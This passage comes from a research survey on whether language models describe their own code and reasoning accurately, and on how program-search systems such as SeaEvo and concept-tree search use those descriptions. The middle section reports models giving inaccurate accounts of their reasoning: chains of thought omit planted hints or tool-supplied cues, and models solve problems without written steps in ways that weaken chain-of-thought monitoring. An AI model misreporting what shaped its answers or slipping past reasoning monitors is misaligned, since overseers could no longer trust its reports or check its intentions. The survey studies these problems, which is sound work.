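A placeholder stands in for code that the description said would be there. Sometimes the description is instead too vague for the code to contradict it. A plan for the circle-packing program might specify "annealing with restarts" but not when to restart or from which arrangement, so two competent programmers could write different algorithms from it.

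Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAMBIG*, collected 660 descriptions of research methods that each leave one essential decision open. Of these, 163 have real gaps, reported by people who got stuck trying to implement published work. The researchers made the other 497 by removing or altering one detail in a complete description.

The researchers tested what happens when a model writes code despite missing information. For 20 of the artificial cases, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a fuller specification, then wrote code from it. The code ran in 70% of cases but implemented the intended detail in only 30%, so at least 8 of the 20 programs ran but did something other than the original method. When the researchers supplied the missing information, 95% of the programs ran and 90% had the intended detail.

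The model had no way of knowing which option the original researchers had chosen, so the 30% is not a rate of mistakes. If gaps in a plan lead to several different programs, all of them can match the plan, and the search can learn little about the others from the score of one. Ma and colleagues checked 24 proposals that language models had written and researchers had selected for implementation, and confirmed gaps of this kind in seven.

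A model could avoid the problem by asking, but only if it notices that something is missing. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of 13 models, identified the missing decision in 16.0% of the real cases when it also had to classify the gap, and in 40.5% when it only had to describe the gap. When told what the gap was, it asked a suitable question or proposed a suitable check in about 80% of cases.

### Can another model spot the mismatch?

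Camyla's audit relies on one model comparing another's proposal with its code. In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) measured how well models make such comparisons between published papers and the code released with them. In one example, a paper describes a layer that scales and shifts its input by two learned quantities. The code first squeezes both quantities into the range from 0 to 1, which the paper does not mention.

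Their dataset contains 635 such discrepancies. People had found 92 of them in real projects, and GPT-5 created the other 543 by editing code. The researchers gave 22 models a paper and its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones.

Models mainly fail to notice these mismatches on their own. While building the dataset, Baumgärtner and Gurevych showed two models each real discrepancy with its original report, and kept only those that could be verified from the evidence. So models could generally recognise these mismatches when someone pointed them out, much as GPT-5.6-Sol could deal with a gap once it had the gap's location.

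The models were also better at avoiding false alarms than at finding every discrepancy. In a closer study of 20 papers, experts checked reports that matched no discrepancy in the dataset and found that 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were correct. Together, the new and known discrepancies totaled 129, and each of the three models studied found between 41% and 56% of them. When such a model reports no discrepancies, this is therefore weak evidence that a description is accurate.

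Models were best at finding steps that the paper describes but the code lacks, which correspond to spurious concepts in a program's label set. They were worst at finding important steps in the code that the paper leaves out, which correspond to missed concepts. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that a paper works as a checklist, since everything in it should appear in the code, whereas code contains many details that a paper doesn't need to mention.

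It's hard to say how these results carry over to an archive of programs. Models did worse on longer inputs, and a typical codebase in the dataset is about 39,000 tokens (word fragments), far longer than one circle-packing program, so models may do better on the archive. But most models also did worst on the newest papers, which suggests that having a paper in the training data helps, and a program that a search has just produced can't be in any model's training data.

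### Searching in both directions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dude* that a single model tends to start from the paper and look for matching code, so it overlooks whatever appears only in the code. Their system, Dude, divides the work among several agents and searches in both directions. One agent extracts claims from the paper, and another looks for the code that implements them. Then an agent picks out notable steps in the code, and another looks for them in the paper.

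A simple version of this design found more discrepancies but raised many more false alarms, for two reasons. Papers describe methods in general terms, and agents would settle on one reading of a sentence, then report a discrepancy when the code followed another valid reading. Agents also reported trivial code details that no paper would include.

Dude addresses each problem. When an explanation seems to rely on assumptions that the paper doesn't state, one agent returns to the paper for a more exact description and another rechecks the code, for up to two rounds by default. Dude also filters out steps found in the code that have little bearing on the paper's contribution. The table shows results with GPT-5.4. Recall is the share of the 92 real discrepancies that a method found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct, excluding valid reports of discrepancies not in the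 dataset. The last two columns come from a separate test on 20 recent conference papers.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Valid reports, new papers | Invalid reports, new papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single model | 58.7% | 91.5% | 29 | 3 |
| Single model told to search both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% | 31 | 8 |
| Simple multi-agent version | 75.0% | 74.2% | 46 | 21 |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 45 | 3 |

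Without the filter, Dude's precision fell to 74.3%, while its recall rose by only one point. Without the rounds of rechecking, recall fell to 75.0% and precision to 87.3%. The full system used only 7% more tokens than a single model.

This is a large improvement, and it shows that models can find more discrepancies by reading than the 46.7% reported by Baumgärtner and Gurevych. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used a different model to judge whether a report matched a known discrepancy. Dude still missed 18 of the 92. Nobody knows how many discrepancies the new papers contain.

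Checking a search's concept labels this way would require comparisons in both directions, from labels to code and from code to labels. Going through the labels one by one can reveal a label that the code doesn't implement, but not a concept in the code that has no label. False alarms would also be harder to avoid. When Dude's agents disagree about what a sentence means, they can go back to the paper for detail. A label such as "simulated annealing" comes with no paper and leaves open the cooling schedule, the size of the moves and much else, so an agent that assumes a particular cooling schedule could report a mismatch in a program that implements simulated annealing correctly.

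## Do models describe their own reasoning accurately, and does that matter for code?

When a model names the wrong method for a program it has just written, it may have misread the code, or it may never have known how it arrived at that code. Studies of how well models report on their own reasoning, mostly using sums, multiple-choice questions and small games, have found that the reports often leave out things that influenced the answer and sometimes describe a method the model did not use. These findings are weaker evidence about descriptions of code than about reports of reasoning, because anyone can examine a program without knowing how the model came up with it.

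### How a model adds 36 and 59

The closest parallel to a misdescribed algorithm is a piece of arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers when it gives the answer immediately. For 36 + 59, they found two calculations running side by side:

- A rough calculation combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
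- An exact calculation looks only at the last digits. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, and it is partly accurate, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final digit, 5. But in the circuit the researchers found, the tens digit comes from the rough estimate, not from a carried 1. If the explanation were a set of concept labels, it would include a spurious concept, "carrying", and miss a real one, "rough estimate". Checking the answer would not reveal the error, because both methods give 95.

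To find the two calculations, the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, because a single neuron in a language model typically takes part in many unrelated functions. The substitute replaces the neurons with 30 million "features", few of which are active at any time and many of which respond to something a person can name. To see what a feature responds to, the researchers plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features activated which others as the model produced the answer 95, removed the ones that made little difference, and grouped the rest by hand.

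The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it by interfering with the model. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. This fits the diagram, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became the one for 9 + 9. The fit was less exact when they suppressed the features for the final 9 and the model answered 91, where the same logic would give 92.

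The model might also have switched to carrying when it expected to explain itself. To check, Lindsey and colleagues again traced how it produced the 95, this time in the conversation where they asked for an explanation, and found the same features active.

This is one example from one model released in 2024. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark give another account of addition, based on three other models, and it doesn't include carrying a 1 either. They found that these models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they argue that the models manipulate the helix to produce the sum.

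Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model gives a false explanation because it learns to add and to explain in different ways. Training on sums shapes the circuits that produce correct answers, whereas the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text. Explanations of sums like this one usually describe carrying, and nothing in the training forces the model's explanation to match its circuit.

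### What written reasoning leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer after giving it. Newer reasoning models write out a chain of thought first, which can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. Researchers often test whether the chain of thought is complete by planting a hint in the prompt, a method that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a model answers B to a question, but answers C when the prompt mentions that someone thinks the answer is C. If the chain of thought gives factual reasons for C and never mentions the hint, it has left out something that changed the answer.

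In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in its reasoning least often, in 39.7% of these cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which used the same six kinds of hint, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

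These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but much of the difference may arise simply because a final answer is usually shorter than the reasoning and leaves most of it out. Either way, a system that stores only the final answer would lose most of the acknowledgments.

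In a more recent experiment, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions with no agreed answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The hint was evidence of someone's preferences, placed either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. Some versions summarized the preferences plainly, while others included raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

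The researchers counted how often the answer followed the preference and how often the reasoning included a decision to follow it. If 50 out of 100 answers follow the preference and the decision appears in the reasoning for 20 of those, the stated rate is 20/50 = 0.4. The other 30 answers follow the preference without any such decision in the reasoning.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came from a tool. The gap for tools ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing models to name the source of relevant information narrowed this gap for only seven of them, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 0.07. Some of the silent matches may be coincidences, although the researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model had taken no firm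 position without the evidence.

Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in unaltered tasks, such as a model using different arguments to support the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions. It found fewer inconsistencies in models trained to reason at length, but still some.

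Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a news report on the institute's tests, says that without written steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only managed problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better basic training, since models that predict text more accurately also reason better without a written chain of thought.

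### Learning a task without being able to explain it

In the hint experiments, a model might detect the hint's influence and not mention it. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes a different test, in which researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to do new tasks without writing out steps, then asked them for the rule.

One task required a subtraction that the instructions never mentioned. The prompt contained one table that matched Greek letters to numbers and another that matched numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to subtract the smaller number from the larger and name the colour that matched the result. For example, if α is 12, β is 5 and 7 is green, the answer for α and β is green. The tables changed every time, so the model couldn't memorise the answers. A model that succeeded was therefore probably computing the difference internally,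 and an explanation that left out subtraction would be wrong.

The other tasks were sorting lists of numbers, solving chess puzzles, and playing an invented game on a 4×4 board. In the game, a piece can capture only from squares that form a checkerboard pattern. After training the models, the researchers asked them to justify their moves and, in a separate conversation, to state the rules of every task except chess. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the correct rules, judged the replies.

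The models got better at the tasks but generally could not give correct reasons for what they did, and they often invented rules. One said a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was of the special kind, which is not a rule of the game. Sorting was a partial exception. Both models could usually say that the lists were in increasing order, although they sometimes claimed the order was alphabetical.

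Even the correct answers about sorting may have been guesses. In another version of the table task, the model had to add the numbers instead of subtracting them. It often stated this rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training. A correct explanation is weak evidence of self-knowledge when the rule is also the most obvious guess.

In a further experiment with the board game, the researchers rewarded correct moves and let the models write out their reasoning. Both models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules.

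These results may not apply to large models that know a subject well. The training was so narrow that the models often did worse when the task changed slightly, and long training on chess damaged their ability to explain anything about chess. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell whether the models lack self-knowledge or have lost the ability to explain in general.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

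Models can learn to report on themselves more accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to explain what their internal features represent, how changes to their internal activity would affect the output, and which parts of the input mattered. The models often lacked this skill before training. On all three tasks, a model trained to explain itself did better than other models trained to explain it. The researchers call this advantage privileged access. A model was also better at explaining another model that resembled it.

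That last finding suggests that similarity could explain the advantage, because no model resembles a given model more closely than itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a dispute about this. In one study, models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it, and the researchers concluded that the models had privileged access to information about themselves. Others argued that similarity accounts for the whole effect. The paper also describes a test by Laine and colleagues in which a model had to predict which of two decision rules it would use in a situation that both fitted equally well. Every model tested did only slightly better than chance.

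Training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, so explanations that were correct at the start can become out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) kept the training explanations fixed and found that the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than they matched the ones it had learned from. This result is harder to explain by imitation, and it suggests that the explanations draw at least partly on the model's current behaviour.

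Training on self-explanation can also carry over to new situations. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their prompt-editing experiments to train two models to predict how an edit would change their own answers. Both models improved substantially, and they also improved on tests with planted hints, which were not in the training. A model could make these predictions by learning which kinds of edit usually matter, and the researchers do not claim that the models introspect.

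Without such training, models do badly at this. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail overwhelmingly at estimating what they would have decided in different circumstances. Its remedy is to let the model send the altered question to a copy of itself and see the answer. This replaces a self-report with an experiment, and anyone who can run the program in question has the same option.

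### What carries over to code

None of these experiments tested whether models that misreport their reasoning also misdescribe their programs. The addition example shows how the two can come apart. These four lines add two-digit numbers `a` and `b`:

```
ones = a % 10 + b % 10
carry = ones // 10
tens = a // 10 + b // 10 + carry
return 10 * tens + ones % 10
```

`%` gives the remainder after a division and `//` gives the whole-number part. For 36 and 59, `ones` is 15, `carry` is 1 and `tens` is 9, so the program returns 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its own sum accurately describes this program. A model could write these lines and describe them correctly, but still be wrong about how it adds numbers itself.

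The program is also much easier to inspect than the model. Anthropic's researchers needed a substitute model with millions of features and still got only a partial picture of the original. A person can read the program's four lines or print the value of `carry`. Deleting `+ carry` changes the result from 95 to 85, which confirms that the program relies on the carried 1. Longer programs take more work to inspect, but the findings do not depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge.

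Some researchers use code to make reasoning checkable. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, for example in Python, and a computer runs it to get the answer. This ensures that the steps written in the program are the ones that produced the answer. It doesn't guarantee that the model accurately explains why it wrote the program or describes the program correctly in English.

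The percentages from the hint tests measure how often a model's reasoning mentions an influence. They can't be used to estimate how often a model mislabels programs, because a description of code can be true without mentioning where the idea came from.

The tendency to give the most familiar explanation probably carries over from self-reports to descriptions of code. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method for a sum, much as GPT-4 described the textbook merge sort when reading an altered one. But a model reading code, unlike one reporting on its own circuits, has the evidence against the familiar explanation in its prompt. More capable models can use that evidence better, and newer models' higher scores on altered code are consistent with this.

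The evidence for privileged access gives little reason to think that the model that wrote a program is best placed to describe it. That evidence concerns computations that other models can't see, but any model can read a finished program. A second model may even have an advantage, since it has not seen the plan and so won't assume that the code follows it.

A plan is partly a report on the model's reasoning, but it can also influence the code, because the model reads the plan while writing the code. As models get better at reasoning without writing it down, their code may depend less on their stated plans. This is a serious problem for people who monitor a model's intentions. It matters less for a search that uses only what the program does, because the search can compare the code with the plan however the model produced them.

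A description of a program is harder to check when the program uses a neural network for part of its work. Camyla's programs, for instance, train networks to outline parts of medical images. Anyone can read the code to check whether it divides an image according to the complexity of each region. But a claim that the trained network relies on those divisions to find the edge of the optic disc is about the network's internal workings, and is hard to check for the same reasons as a claim about how Claude adds.

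The evidence on self-reports applies most directly when a model says why it wrote a program. Suppose it writes, "I replaced the random start with a grid because the parent wasted its early steps." We can check the code for a grid and run the parent to see whether its early steps achieved anything, but neither check can show that the wasted steps were the model's reason. It may have taken the grid from another program in the prompt, and the hint tests suggest it would leave that out. The models tested by Gema and colleagues were less likely to state a decision when they had to infer what to do from raw material, and programs in a prompt are raw material. Programs with high scores are also helpful hints, and Young cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned fewer than 2% of helpful hints but 94.6% of harmful ones.

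The designer of a search can test such a claim without relying on the model's account by removing the other program from the prompt and sampling many new children. If grids are much rarer among these children, that program was probably an important source of the idea.

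## How do search systems use descriptions to choose programs?

The harm a false description can do depends on how the search uses it. Some systems only show descriptions to the model while it writes the next program. Others use them to group programs in the archive or to choose parent programs. One recent design searches over the descriptions themselves and writes code only to test them.

### Thoughts as context

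*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 write a short description, called a thought, before writing each program. The archive stored each thought with its code and score. The system is old for this field, but *MuEvo* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

Its main test was online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a program must place each one immediately in a bin of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. The model writes a function that scores the bins, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The Stanford CS/MS&E 331 course slides *Evolution of Heuristics* show one stored thought, which mentions how full the bins are, an exponentially decaying factor and "dynamic adjustment". The last phrase could describe almost any rule that responds to the state of the bins.

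The model receives the thoughts in five kinds of prompt for writing new programs. One shows it five earlier programs with their thoughts and asks for a program as different from them as possible. Another asks it to find the ideas the earlier programs share and write a program that builds on those ideas. The other three ask it to modify, retune or simplify a single program.

The system selects parents by score and doesn't use the thoughts. It ranks the N programs in its population from best to worst score and picks the program with rank r with probability proportional to 1/(r + N). With 20 programs, the best is only about 1.9 times as likely to be picked as the worst, because their weights are 1/21 and 1/40. The system also uses only the score to decide which programs survive to the next round. A false thought can therefore mislead the model that reads it, but it doesn't affect its program's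 chance of becoming a parent.

Liu and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions, running each three times. The table shows the percentage by which the number of bins exceeded a theoretical minimum.

| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code only | 2.92 | 1.25 | 3.53 | 2.57 |
| Prompts show and return thoughts only | 3.72 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
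| Prompts show both, return thoughts only | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Prompts show and return both | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

In the two versions that return only thoughts, a separate call to the model turns each thought into code so that the evaluator can score it.

Combining thoughts with code helped on this task. The code-only search did no better than asking GPT-3.5 for 10,000 unrelated programs and keeping the best, which gave 2.44%. Searching with thoughts alone was not much better, presumably because a few sentences leave out the constants and formulas that a good packing rule needs.

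It is less clear why the thoughts helped. Writing a plan first can improve a model's code even if the plan is then discarded, and the code-only version removed both the planning and the stored thoughts. A version that wrote thoughts but hid them from later prompts would have separated the two effects. No version used deliberately wrong thoughts, so the experiment can't show that the thoughts' accuracy mattered.

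A second comparison gave a more mixed result. Both versions used only the prompt that asks for a different program, one with thoughts and one without. The program from the version with thoughts did better on four of six test sets. On the other two, which had bins five times larger than those used in the search, it wasted 55.5% and 54.8%, compared with 12.5% and 32.0% for code alone.

### Strategies as a map of the archive

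SeaEvo, the 2026 system built by Luo and colleagues, uses descriptions to organise the whole archive. It is an added layer that runs on top of an existing search system, such as OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve, and leaves that system's parent selection unchanged. A normal step goes like this:

1. The underlying system picks a parent by its own rule.
2. SeaEvo groups the archive into five clusters according to the programs' strategies, the short statements that the model wrote before the code. To do this, it turns each strategy into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.
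3. It retrieves two other strategies, one from the parent's cluster and one from another cluster chosen at random.
4. The model receives the parent's code and the two retrieved strategies with their scores, but not their code. In a single response it diagnoses the parent's weakness, states a new strategy in one to three sentences, and writes the program.
5. The evaluator scores the program, and the archive stores it with its strategy and embedding.

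One example task is to order database transactions so that the whole batch finishes as early as possible. The model's diagnosis was that the parent program treated all transactions alike. Its new strategy was to find the transaction that finishes last and try moving it earlier, and it then wrote a program for this strategy.

When the evaluator reports results on separate test cases, SeaEvo chooses within a cluster by the fraction of all cases that the parent fails and the candidate solves. If the parent fails 6 of 20 cases and a candidate solves 4 of those 6, the candidate scores 4/20 = 0.2. The second retrieved strategy gets credit only for solving cases that both the parent and the first strategy fail. Circle packing has no separate cases, so SeaEvo takes the highest-scoring program in each cluster. The wording of the strategies matters more there, because only the clusters keep the two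 retrieved strategies from being near-copies.

Every ten generations, the system gives the model the archive's strategies and scores in another call, again without code. The model lists which directions are working, which have stalled and which are untried, and the system adds its advice to later prompts. In one run on spreading work evenly across graphics processors (GPUs), the model listed a zigzag method of assigning work under both the working and the stalled directions, then advised dropping it. Two generations later, the score rose from about 0.126 to 0.168. The advice seems to have been useful even though the analysis was contradictory.

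### What SeaEvo gained

Luo and colleagues ran each set-up three times for 100 generations. The table shows average scores on four systems tasks with Gemini 3 Flash; higher scores are better.

| Task | OpenEvolve | With SeaEvo | ShinkaEvolve | With SeaEvo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prism: placing AI models on GPUs | 24.02 | 26.18 | 26.27 | 43.61 |
| TXN: ordering transactions | 3,587 | 3,811 | 3,481 | 3,886 |
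| EPLB: balancing load across GPUs | 0.1260 | 0.1535 | 0.1326 | 0.1958 |
| LLM-SQL: reordering table columns | 0.7117 | 0.7104 | 0.6998 | 0.7200 |

SeaEvo's average relative improvement is 20.6%, with gains of about 9% over OpenEvolve and 32% over ShinkaEvolve. Much of the 32% comes from one Prism run that scored 78.0. The other two Prism runs averaged 26.4, almost the same as ShinkaEvolve without SeaEvo, and leaving out the 78.0 run reduces the overall gain to about 12%. Three further Prism runs scored 26.3, 29.8 and 42.9, so the high score was not entirely luck, but SeaEvo seems to raise the chance of a large jump on Prism more than it improves a typical run.

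On packing 26 circles in a square, SeaEvo raised ShinkaEvolve's average from 2.520 to 2.630. Luo and colleagues also tested SeaEvo's parts separately on this task. A search with none of them averaged 2.502. Adding only one part gave 2.504 for writing strategies before the code, 2.522 for retrieving strategies from clusters, and 2.563 for the periodic summary. These differences are uncertain, with three runs each and standard deviations of around 0.08 for the single parts, but the summary alone also gave the largest gain on the transaction task. That makes accurate strategy descriptions more important, because the model that writes the summary is given only strategies and scores and can't check them against the code.

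SeaEvo also reduced the cost of model calls by 18% to 42% in four comparisons, mainly by using shorter prompts. This saving doesn't depend on whether the strategies describe the code accurately.

Luo and colleagues also mapped the embeddings of SeaEvo's strategies. ShinkaEvolve doesn't store such strategies, so for its programs they embedded the code comments. The two systems' best programs lie in different regions of the maps, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that SeaEvo finds different kinds of algorithm. The separation may partly reflect differences in writing style between strategies and comments.

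### Nobody checks the strategy

SeaEvo never checks whether the finished code follows the strategy it stores. In most steps, a model writes both in one response. In one step out of five, the underlying system writes the program in its usual way and a model describes the result afterwards, so the archive contains both plans for programs and descriptions of finished ones.

The record-setting Prism program shows how the two can differ. Each GPU in this task has a pressure that rises with the demand for its models and falls with its free memory, and the aim is to lower the highest pressure. According to Luo and colleagues, the strategy was to remove models from the two most crowded GPUs, starting with those that cause the most pressure for their size, and put them back by "regret" insertion, which gives priority to the model with the largest difference between its best and second-best places.

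The printed program removes models from the two most crowded GPUs, choosing them by demand alone and ignoring their size. It then shuffles them and puts each one back on the best GPU available or, about one time in five, the second best. A comment mentions regret, but the program never calculates it. As concept labels, "remove and reinsert" would be correct, "regret insertion" would be spurious, and "random order" would be a missed concept.

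A later step that retrieved this strategy would show the model "regret insertion" beside a score of 78 that regret insertion did not produce. In this run, the later generations fell back to scores of 25 or 26. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the method's sensitivity to random choices, and there is no evidence that the inaccurate strategy caused it.

The mismatch is milder in the printed EPLB program. As one of the run's strategies proposed, it uses the D'Hondt method, a formula for allocating parliamentary seats, to decide how many copies of each component to make. But Luo and colleagues credit the run's final improvement to a rule that compares the loads on either side of each boundary between GPUs, and the printed program only cuts the total load into equal parts. The program may come from another run with nearly the same score. In both this case and the previous one, the description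 got the general idea right but a specific technique wrong, though two programs are too few to show how often such gaps occur.

An inaccurate strategy can also make the clusters less reliable. If two strategies describe the same code in different words, SeaEvo may treat one idea as two families, the kind of double counting it was meant to prevent.

### Concepts as weights on parents

In SeaEvo, a description affects the model's input after a parent program is chosen. Contrastive Concept-Tree Search (Leleu et al.) uses descriptions to choose the parent.

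After the model writes a program, it receives a second prompt containing the code and the tree of concepts found so far. It then labels the program with the concepts that the code uses, and can add new ones to the tree. Broad concepts are above specific ones, so "simulated annealing" might be below "local search". A program labeled with a concept must also be labeled with every concept above it, so one wrong specific label can add several broader ones.

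The search then splits the archive at a threshold score into good and bad programs. In each group, it estimates how often a program has concept v, given that it has the concept directly above v:

η(v) = A(v) / B(v)

Here A(v) is the number of programs in the group with concept v, and B(v) is the number with the concept above v. η⁺ is the estimate from good programs, and η⁻ is the estimate from bad ones. If five good programs use local search and four of those use annealing, η⁺ for annealing is 4/5 = 0.8.

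Each program gets a weight w, the ratio of how probable its set of concepts is among good programs to how probable it is among bad ones. The logarithm of w is a sum over all the concepts in the tree, and each concept v contributes

- log(η⁺/η⁻) if the program has v
- log((1 − η⁺)/(1 − η⁻)) if it has the concept above v but not v itself
- 0 if it has neither.

The search picks a parent program with probability proportional to w in 85% of cases, and uniformly at random in the rest. A program's own score affects w only by helping to determine the good and bad groups, so a mediocre program with promising concepts can be a more likely parent than the current best.

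Suppose a concept directly below the root appears in 8 of 10 good programs and 3 of 10 bad ones. Every program has the root, so η⁺ = 0.8 and η⁻ = 0.3. A program with the concept scores log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 for it, and one without it scores log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25. If two programs differ only in this concept, the one that has it is e^(0.98 + 1.25) ≈ 9.3 times as likely to be picked. The rule therefore also penalises a program when the labelling model misses a useful concept that the program uses.

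### Smoothing and rare concepts

These estimates break down for rare concepts. If no good program has a concept, η⁺ is 0 and any program with that concept gets a weight of 0. Leleu and colleagues avoid this by adding small constants to the counts:

η(v) = (A(v) + 0.1) / (B(v) + 0.1 + 10)

In the example, η⁺ becomes 8.1/20.1 = 0.40 and η⁻ becomes 3.1/20.1 = 0.15. The log ratio hardly changes, from 0.98 to 0.96. The penalty for lacking the concept shrinks much more, from −1.25 to −0.35, so the program with the concept is now about 3.7 times as likely to be picked as the one without it, down from 9.3 times.

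Even with the constants, rare labels still have a lot of influence. A concept that appears in one of the ten good programs and none of the bad ones has a ratio of 1.1/0.1 = 11, compared with 2.6 for the concept that appears in eight good programs and three bad ones. Similarly, a label that appears on one bad program and no good ones can divide a program's weight by 11. The effect fades quickly with more evidence, because one bad program with the same label brings a ratio of 11 back to about 1. But a run of 25 programs may not revisit every concept.

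The same ratios influence what the model tries next. Besides choosing a parent, the search picks a concept with nothing below it in the tree to request in the prompt. It picks concept v with probability

p(v) = 0.95 · R(v) / ΣR + 0.05 · N(v) / ΣN

where R(v) is the smoothed ratio η⁺/η⁻, N(v) is 1/(n + 1) for a concept that the search has already requested n times, and the sums run over all the candidate concepts. The second term gives neglected concepts a small extra chance.

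This creates a loop in which the labels shape the prompt, the prompt shapes the code, and a model labels that code. If the code names the requested concept in a comment but doesn't implement it, the labelling model may accept the comment as evidence that the concept is present. The published method doesn't run programs to check their labels, although Leleu and colleagues include missed concepts in a separate simulation.

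### Results on real tasks

Leleu and colleagues tested the method on four mathematical tasks:

- packing 26 circles in a square
- placing 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible
- packing smaller squares in a square so that their side lengths have the largest possible sum
- constructing probability distributions for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, a problem about how unpredictable the difference of two random numbers can be compared with their sum and other combinations.

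Each set-up ran 60 times for 25 iterations with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three simpler ways of choosing parents were included for comparison: taking the best program, picking at random from the best five, and picking at random from the whole archive. The first two also picked from the whole archive 15% of the time.

Concept-guided selection did better on average than the alternatives across the tasks, and on circle packing it was ahead at every number of iterations. Most of the improvement came from fewer very poor runs. The best runs improved less, perhaps partly because the method treats concepts as independent once the concept above them is present, so it can't learn that two techniques work well only together. Leleu and colleagues leave the problem of guidance for strong programs to future work.

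All the set-ups labelled programs and put concept requests in their prompts, so the experiment is a fair test of using concepts to choose parents. But it can't measure what the requests contribute or whether labelling programs is worthwhile. That would need a comparison with an ordinary search without concepts.

To find out where the gains came from, Leleu and colleagues divided the runs into a better and a worse half by final score and compared the log ratios learned for the ten most useful and the ten most harmful concepts. Both halves had learned similar values for the useful concepts, but the better half had learned much more about the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the search succeeds mainly by learning what to avoid. They suggest that a model starts with many associations from its training that don't suit the task, and that the scores help the search discard them.

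This explanation fits the reduction in very poor runs, but the comparison is a correlation. A run that finds some strong programs for any reason has a clearer contrast between good and bad programs, so it can learn more about harmful concepts. An experiment that kept only the positive or only the negative evidence would test the explanation better.

Avoiding programs with a false label can help a search, just as favouring "simulated annealing" could help when the label really marked programs with a hexagonal grid. The scores could therefore have improved even if many labels were wrong, as long as the labels were consistent.

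It is unclear whether the advantage would hold in a modern search. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a small, cheap model even at the time of the experiment, and a better model might label programs more accurately or need less guidance. Stronger models scored higher on the triangle task, but the researchers ran them only with concept-guided selection, so the result doesn't show whether that rule would still beat others.

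The runs were also short compared with the thousands of samples that AlphaEvolve uses. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites a study by Oved and colleagues, *Evolution or Illusion?*, in which the ranking of search strategies could reverse when the budget changed. A method that prevents poor starts might lose its lead once other methods have had time to recover from them. Leleu and colleagues ran their own method for longer on circle packing, where it matched AlphaEvolve's result after 120 iterations, but they don't report how the simpler rules perform over that many iterations.

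### Searching over the words themselves

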